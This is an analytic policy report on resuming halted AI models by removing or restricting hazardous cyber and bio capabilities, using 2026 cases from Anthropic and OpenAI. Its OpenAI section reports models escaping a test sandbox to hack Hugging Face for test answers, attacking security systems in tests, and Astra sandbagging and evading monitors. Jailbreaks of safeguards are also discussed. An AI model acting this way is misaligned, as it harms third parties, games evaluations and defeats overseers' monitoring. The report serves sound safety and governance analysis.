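# Resuming general AI models with hazardous capabilities removed or restricted

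## What it means to resume with a capability removed or restricted

A general AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising scientific papers, whereas older systems did a single job. A hazardous capability is the ability to give material help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to carry them out. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A government or developer that finds a hazardous capability in a model may call a halt to the model's training, release or use.

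One option is to let a developer resume paused work on condition that the hazardous capability has been removed from the model or that only approved people can use it. Whether a policy can rely on this option depends on how well the removal or restriction withstands attempts to undo it.

### What a halt stops

A halt can apply to training, internal use, or release to customers. A halt on release does not stop engineers and automated agents already using the model inside the company. A halt on training freezes an unfinished model's abilities but leaves older models in service. All three kinds occurred in 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks and kept some internal work on hold until it met a stricter security standard. Anthropic withdrew two finished models from all customers after a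 US government directive.

The resumption condition is whatever someone must show or do before halted work may restart. It lets the developer know what to work on and the assessor know what to test. If no condition is set, the length of the halt depends on negotiation and patience. Proposals for pausing AI development often include one. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, would let developers restart only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

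A requirement to remove or restrict a hazardous capability concerns what a model can do and for whom. Because of how models learn, this is harder to check than the many conditions that concern a model's surroundings, such as the security of the computers that train it.

### How a model comes to have a capability

A model is a very large network of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

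Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's broad knowledge comes from this stage, including any virology or computer security in the data. A developer who later decides that some of the material should have been left out has to pay to repeat pretraining or find another way to remove or restrict what the model learned from it.

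Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. It costs far less than pretraining, so outsiders can do it if they have the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to teach the model how to behave, including when to refuse, and to improve its mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Some of a model's programming skill therefore comes from practice rather than from documents that the developer could have left out of the training data.

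After training, the model works from its weights and its context, which is the text available to it during use. Context includes the user's question, the conversation so far, attached documents and search results. It doesn't change the weights, but the model can reason about anything in it.

Customers rarely use a model on its own. Companies build it into a larger system (GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it), which may include filters that check inputs and outputs.

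### Removal and restriction

Suppose two developers have promised that their models will not provide exploits, and a user asks for one. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, to make the software do something its owner never allowed.

The first developer has used removal. Her model cannot write a working exploit, only code that fails. A thief with a copy of the weights would get the same result, and so would one of her own engineers with every filter switched off. She could have removed the capability by data filtering (leaving hazardous material out of the training data) or by unlearning (training a finished model further until it loses the capability).

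The second developer has restricted the capability. His model can write the exploit, but he has trained it to refuse or added a classifier, a separate detector that blocks hazardous requests and answers. He may also offer vetted access, which gives fuller capability to users whose identity and purpose he has checked.

Current products mostly follow the second developer's approach. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says customers may use that later model to discover vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them, which is almost exactly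 the restriction in the example. A model restricted in this way can still be highly capable of what it is trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, which was trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws.

The two developers' models may look identical to users, since neither provides an exploit. An assessor who only types in requests will have trouble telling them apart, and most tests of unlearning work this way. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model is not equivalent to its outputs, because information can remain in the weights after a method has stopped it from appearing in answers. The paper counts only training without the data as true removal, and classes most unlearning of generative models as suppression of outputs. *Open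 Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view, that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave the underlying mechanisms largely intact. A developer's claim that unlearning has removed a capability should therefore be tested, since the capability may still be there, restricted by changes to the weights.

Removing a capability promises more protection than restricting it, but it also denies the capability to legitimate users. A defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious cannot get one from a model with that capability removed, whatever her credentials. Barez and colleagues add that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new settings. Restriction lets the developer serve defenders and refuse attackers, provided the developer can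 tell them apart.

### Why restart in part

A partial restart is attractive because most people who use a general model never ask it for anything close to help with a weapon, and halting the whole model cuts off their harmless uses too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They still triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the share of sessions that called for hazardous help must have been smaller still.

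That figure doesn't measure the value of the sessions it counts, and an average can hide a heavy burden on a few users. A vaccine researcher or a network defender might run into the safeguards every day. Anthropic later took advice from outside experts and retrained its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer benign requests, which suggests that the original boundary was hindering ordinary users to some extent. Still, the basic arithmetic supports a narrower rule, if that rule works.

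A developer also has less to show for a partial restart than for a full one. A full restart would require persuading the assessor that the hazardous capability is tolerable in everybody's hands, which may never be possible for some capabilities. Showing that the capability is gone or well guarded is at least a bounded task.

The main objection is that the hazardous capability may not be separable from the model's other capabilities. Bogen and colleagues tell policymakers to resist the idea of a model that can do "everything but X". They cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the same hope for personal computers the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. A general-purpose computer is useful because it can be put to new uses, and there is no simple way to exclude the bad ones.

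This objection seems stronger in some fields than in others. Exploit writing is a form of programming, and Barez and colleagues give it as their example of a capability that a model might rebuild from basic programming concepts. Parts of biology may be easier to separate out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, so a developer can keep it out of a model by leaving out those documents. This hypothesis has little bearing on skills that draw on everything a model has learned.

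A total halt does have one clear advantage, which is that checking that a service is switched off is much easier than checking that a capability is gone.

### Three ways the capability comes back

Fine-tuning can restore a removed capability, which is called relearning, and can undo some forms of restriction. Relearning can be quick. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which unlearned models recovered hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text. Data filtering has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights on data without biothreat-related documents, then fine-tuned them on such documents. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning can also undo a trained refusal, which depends on the weights, but it does not alter a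 classifier that runs as a separate program on the developer's servers.

Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter (releasing "open weights") weakens restriction most, because the classifier, account checks and monitoring all run on the developer's machines, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. A removed capability is still missing from every downloaded copy, but downloaders can fine-tune the model unmonitored for as long as they like, which may restore the capability. Publication also can't be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 because the model ran under its control, but no one can recall open weights. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect as publication.

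Information supplied in context is a particular threat to removal. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave their filtered models the relevant abstract with each question. The models did well even though they had never learned the material. In the exploit example, the first developer's model might fail on its own but succeed when the user attaches a researcher's account of how the attack works.

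Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the document through a search tool could read it without the model, so the model's extra help is likely to be limited. But Bogen and colleagues raise the case of a user who already has a recipe and cannot follow it until the model explains the difficult parts. This worry grows as models get better at explaining and acting on what they read.

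Restriction handles attached documents better than removal does, because a classifier can inspect the document and the answer as well as the question. But restriction is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a safeguard into allowing a forbidden request. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak.

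Attackers can also combine these routes. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models and then supplied the documents as well, every defence they tested failed. This shows that a model can pass a test of each route separately and still fail when an attacker uses both. Their questions were a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge and their models were small, so the result does not show that anyone could have built a weapon.

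### From application to decision

The developer who wants to restart is the applicant. The assessor may be a government body, an outside evaluator or, where the developer halted voluntarily, a separate team in the same company. Their work runs roughly in this order:

1. They establish what the halt covers and which finding led to it. A worry about exploit writing calls for different work from a worry about virology.
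2. They define the hazardous capability narrowly enough to test. In the exploit example, they have to settle whether finding a vulnerability counts, or only writing the code that uses it.
3. The applicant chooses removal, restriction or a mixture, according to who will hold the model afterwards. If the weights are going to be public, restriction on the developer's servers is no help.
4. The applicant carries out the work and measures the result, including any loss of ordinary ability.
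5. The assessor tries to bring the capability back, by fine-tuning, by supplying documents and search tools, and by doing both at once. Testers call the effort to get the most out of a model elicitation. A feeble effort will make a poor removal look like a good one.
6. If any of the capability remains, the assessor attacks the refusals and classifiers with jailbreaks and examines how the applicant decides who gets vetted access.
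7. The assessor decides which activities may restart and on what terms. Permission to serve a model from the company's own computers need not include permission to publish its weights, and the terms should state what later discovery would bring the halt back.

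## Two halts in 2026 and the terms on which work restarted

In the summer of 2026, two American developers halted work on their strongest models because of the models' cyber capabilities, then restarted it within weeks. The US government forced the first halt, on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI chose the second itself, after its models broke into another company's systems and a newer model, Astra, proved even more capable. Neither company removed the capability before restarting, so the two cases are evidence about restriction and about how loose the terms of a restart can be.

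### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Government officials also tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

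That approval lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

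The order was formally an export control, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. The order was also poorly suited to a concern about cyber capability, since it depended on a user's nationality rather than on what the user asked the model to do. Its legal basis was doubtful too. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), pointed out that the department had long treated remote use of software as outside export law if no code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order thrown out.

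Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic learned of the suspected jailbreak from officials, who at first gave it only verbal evidence.

Talks went on almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which partly restored access to Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 off. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign staff, and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more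 than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could name every organisation that would have it, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards preventing misuse by anyone who signed up.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

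### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic mainly objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Its staff tried the same tasks on weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The exploit demonstration appeared in its account of 30 June. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would, if applied to every leading developer, stop nearly all new releases.

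Administration officials gave a very different account to Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had failed to take the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

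These accounts can't both be right about what the bypass unlocked, and the public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once advised on an international arms-export agreement, read the research and told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that it showed the ordinary defensive work of finding flaws, fixing them and writing tests to confirm that the fixes hold. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, so her reading isn't wholly independent, but Anthropic's claim about weaker models is specific enough for others to test, while the officials offered only a characterisation from unnamed sources.

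A better argument for the government is that a bypass found within three days of launch is evidence that the safeguard is weak, whatever the researchers asked for. CyberScoop reports that officials used similar reasoning, arguing that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Showing that a weaker model can produce the same output doesn't answer this argument, because someone might use the same technique to ask for something worse.

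Anthropic replied that the technique would not have extended that far. It said it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously to create a safety margin, and that the bypass got into that margin without exposing any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. This seems plausible, but an outsider would need Amazon's report and the government's own tests to confirm it. Amazon told Fox Business that it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

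Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand how to grade a jailbreak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends a standing process in which government testers reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and only then choose a response. Anthropic has since proposed a scale of its own, with four criteria:

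- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can get hold of it

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon bypass would score near the bottom on the first of these. If both sides had accepted such a scale before 12 June, they could have argued about the score instead of about which side had been slow to return calls.

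### What the government tested and what Anthropic promised

Officials have said little publicly about testing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that assesses AI models. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, S&P Global (2026) reported.

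Lutnick was no more specific when he lifted the controls. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and he cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Fox Business wrote in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded him.

The most direct claim about testing is Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought well of the safeguards already in place on 12 June, the new classifier is unlikely to have been the whole reason for the restart.

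Anthropic's promises were presumably the rest of the reason. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

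Anthropic's own list is more concrete. The company promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff to help. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, supply researchers and computing power for joint work, and help write a shared industry standard. These commitments are useful, but they mostly concern future models and the relationship with the government. None limits what Fable 5 can do or sets a level of jailbreak resistance below which the model would have to be withdrawn again.

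Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained on 3 August that the department and Anthropic had negotiated all this out of public view. They asked what criteria the administration uses to impose, narrow and lift restrictions, and in particular how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. By then OpenAI was dealing with a more serious incident of its own.

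### The Hugging Face incident and Astra

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could write exploits. To see the most they could do, it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. Without being told to, the models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

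OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and later said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. In a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen early signs of the same behaviour in late May.

The company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

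On 7 August, OpenAI announced a second concern in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, which roughly means that the model could break into well-defended systems without human help. Although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

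On 18 August OpenAI said it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no exact dates but said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. The pause was only partial. When OpenAI made the announcement, smaller training runs, other research and product work were going ahead, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

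OpenAI described three kinds of change that it wanted in place:

- **Containment.** Any program that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation, and a single breach must not open a path to the internet.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors check the reasoning and actions of advanced models during training and testing with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.
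- **Alignment.** OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended before it went ahead with the largest run.

An inspector could check the first two fairly easily. The third is much harder to check, partly because OpenAI published no threshold for it. On 26 August the company was still holding the largest run while it gathered evidence. It restarted the run on 28 August and said afterwards that the new safety and security requirements were in place. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say what it had learned in those two days or name any outside body that approved the restart. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

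Some of the alignment evidence came out on 1 September. In a test based on the incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard exploit-writing tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved at Hugging Face, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the incident. However, OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, and it cautioned in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

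OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, acknowledged that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, monitoring was one of the three safeguards on which training had restarted, and it was weaker for Astra, the model that had prompted the extra precautions.

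By this point OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, first to organisations in its Daybreak access programme and then, within days, to paying customers and software developers, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

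### The terms compared

OpenAI's case contains two restarts, one of training and one leading to a public release, and they had different terms.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's training | Astra's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | All customer use of both models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Progress towards release, and internal Astra work below the new security standard |
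| **Who decided** | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone | OpenAI | OpenAI, under its own framework |
| **What had to change** | No published condition; Anthropic added a classifier and made promises to the government | Containment, monitoring and evidence of alignment | Stronger protection against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model |
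| **Who checked** | The Commerce Department; CAISI tested the safeguards, by Anthropic's account | OpenAI; it named no outside approver | OpenAI; the outside firm Irregular took part in testing cyber capability |
| **What stayed withheld** | Mythos 5, except for approved organisations; cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers block | Some smaller experimental runs | Advanced cyber work, except for selected testers |

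Both companies' models kept the hazardous capability. Anthropic put a new classifier around Fable 5, and OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. Customers gained or regained access to the products on the basis of these restrictions.

OpenAI restarted training on different terms. The danger at Hugging Face came from what the models did on their own, not from customers misusing them, so checking customers' identities would not have helped. OpenAI instead worked on containing the models, monitoring them and improving their behavior.

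Removing the ability to exploit vulnerabilities would in principle have dealt with this danger, since a model without it can't use them to escape from a test. But OpenAI wanted Astra to help defenders find and fix flaws, and writing exploits may be too close to ordinary programming to remove one skill without damaging the other. Requiring removal might well have meant not building Astra, or making it much less useful for programming.

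The incident also shows a weakness in restriction unrelated to jailbreaks. To measure a model's full capabilities, a developer has to turn off some of the safeguards, and that is when the model is most dangerous. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Those protections were missing in July. A resumption condition that relies on restriction therefore needs separate terms for testing and training, and OpenAI's containment rules are an early attempt at them.

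OpenAI also had more warning than Anthropic. Under the framework it published in 2023, a Critical finding would require it to slow down, whereas Anthropic had no comparable notice of what would trigger an export control. Neither company had a published standard to meet before restarting.

A self-imposed halt is also weak because the developer can change the rules. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. OpenAI kept to its framework in August, but Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company was rewriting it while its largest training run was on hold.

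## Deciding what has to be removed

An applicant and an assessor need a threshold for how much help from the model would be too much, and for whom, and then a list of topics and tasks that the model should no longer be able to handle. The phrase "cyber offence" is too broad because it doesn't identify anything for a developer to delete or test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk in similarly general terms, as a model enabling large-scale attacks by, for example, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

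### How developers word their thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger gets its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the capability to the harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must not have been possible with the tools available around 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

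Cybersecurity meets these criteria. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for it if, without human help, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one set up to resist attack.) A model also reaches the threshold if, given only a goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

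Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

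The footnotes make CB-2 much more specific. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The model's users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must let them do without a world-class specialist, and there may be only hundreds of these specialists.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Baseline for comparison |
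|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI High, biological and chemical** | A novice with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| **OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical** | An expert, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing all the work on a biological threat without a human | None stated |
| **Anthropic CB-1** | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining a known weapon, and using it | None stated |
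| **Anthropic CB-2** | A well-funded, well-trained team | Developing a new weapon without a rare specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| **OpenAI Critical, cyber** | Nobody needed | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or running a novel attack from start to finish | None stated |

Whether a capability has to be removed can depend on the baseline used to judge it. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The baseline in that defence is what attackers can already get. The defence fails if the baseline is the tools of 2021, because none of those weaker models existed then. A fixed baseline like this stops developers from using each other's releases as an excuse, but it can also lead an assessor to demand the removal of something that anyone can download elsewhere.

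The wording also requires judgment about how many systems count as "many" and how much help is significant. OpenAI could test its cyber threshold fairly directly. Because Astra might have seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser flaws that had come to light more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Nobody can test CB-1 this way, since the direct test would be to have a novice build a weapon. Assessors therefore have to rely on substitutes in biology, the field where removal looks most promising.

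A resumption condition should also name the capability level the model must fall below. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. A condition that only required a model to be below CB-2 would allow that model to resume while still able to help novices.

The condition should also name a version of the definition. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to track the threat better, and it put five versions of its policy into effect between late February and early July. Such frequent revision is reasonable for a voluntary policy in a fast-moving field, but an applicant who is halfway through removing a capability needs the definition to stay the same.

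### Knowledge, skill and propensity

These thresholds describe outcomes, so a developer can use them to judge when a model is a concern, but not what to delete from it. To decide what to delete, it helps to separate the model's knowledge, the tasks it can perform, and which of those tasks it will perform rather than refuse.

Knowledge here means facts, such as the result of a particular experiment on a virus. A model usually can't work out such a result by reasoning, so it must either learn it in training or find it in context. If only a few documents contain the fact, a developer can leave them out of the training data.

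Writing an exploit takes much the same skills as other programming: reading code, working out how it handles unexpected input, and trying again when something fails. A model trained without any documents about exploits could still do all of this, and further training on ordinary programming would make it better at it. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities emerge from many pieces of knowledge interacting, sometimes across fields. The developer therefore has no obvious part to remove.

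Propensity is the model's willingness to help with something harmful, or its tendency to do it unasked. Training can change a model's propensity a lot without changing its skill. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was better at writing exploits. Anyone who gets past the refusal can use the full skill, so changing propensity restricts a capability but doesn't remove it.

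Removal therefore works best for knowledge. The developer can identify the material to remove, the assessor can test the removal by asking the model for the missing facts, and the model has little to rebuild them from. For a skill, the assessor has to consider every way the model might rebuild it.

Researchers differ on how cleanly even knowledge can be removed. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe knowledge as distributed and entangled across a model's weights, and they find that methods which assume otherwise are only approximately right in large models. Their view and that of Barez and colleagues can both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because a fact can come from a handful of papers and still leave traces in a great many weights. Data filtering acts on those few papers, while unlearning has to act on the weights across which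 the fact is spread.

Some hazardous capabilities combine factual knowledge with reasoning. Rescuing a failed laboratory experiment, for example, requires diagnosing what went wrong as well as knowing the relevant facts. Removing published protocols from a model may leave much of this ability in place, because much of it comes from general knowledge of biology and good reasoning.

### How much useful work goes too

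Barez and colleagues' main argument against relying on removal is that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. Suppose a developer removes one route for making a dangerous chemical. The model might still use general chemistry to find another route, perhaps one that is harder to detect. The developer could also delete the chemistry behind the second route, but students, drug researchers and safety officers use that chemistry too. As deletions continue, each one improves safety less and makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

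Barez and colleagues suggest the replacement route is possible but did not measure it. There is better evidence on how much removal harms legitimate users. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights. They then gave it ordinary exam questions on neighbouring subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

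| Subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 88% | 82% |
| Virology | 57% | 28% |
| College computer science | 67% | 52% |
| Computer security | 84% | 46% |

General biology knowledge survived fairly well, but performance on introductory virology fell almost to the level of guessing. On the cyber side, the damage spread further into ordinary computer science, though much less in a smaller model. The method was partly at fault, because Li and colleagues set it to preserve general encyclopedia text instead of the neighbouring science. These figures suggest where a developer should look for damage first, but a more precise method might preserve more.

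Biology has the clearest candidates for removal. Li and colleagues argue that a developer can remove knowledge of historical weapons programmes, for instance, with little loss to general biology or to work on countermeasures. It is harder to decide on other topics, such as viral vectors, which are modified viruses that doctors use in gene therapy. Viral vectors were the subject of 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in the first release of Li and colleagues' question set. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but doubt that the general public gains much from this information, though a gene therapy researcher with an ordinary account presumably would.

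Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with restriction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues question whether whole topics such as synthetic biology or chemistry can be targeted for removal. The case for removal in biology is much stronger when the target is a narrow category within a topic.

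**Chemistry** is less well studied. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions but did not try to unlearn the material, because they weren't sure that the lower risk would justify the loss of general ability. Some of their categories, such as avoiding detection by the police, have few legitimate uses, but others draw on the basic properties of compounds, which chemists use every day. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and treats the results as an indicator of chemical capability. If a chemical finding caused the halt, the assessor would need separate chemical tests, because removing a model's knowledge of virology could leave its knowledge of chemistry intact.

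**Cyber** is the hardest of the three areas in which to separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge. Li and colleagues directed their unlearning with a list of keywords that included malware analysis, reverse engineering, penetration testing and vulnerability research, all of which are ordinary defensive work. Malware analysts take malicious programs apart, often by reverse engineering, to learn how to stop them. Penetration testers attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does.

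A model without these skills would be of little use to the people who do that work. It would also be worse at checking whether a repair closes a security hole, because that requires understanding how an attacker would try to get through it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may harm defenders as much as attackers. Attackers can also switch to another developer's model, but a defender may be unable to if their employer has approved only one product.

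Astra's test on recent browser flaws is an example of what would be lost. Astra found two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The ability that put Astra over the Critical threshold also gave the maintainers a chance to fix both vulnerabilities.

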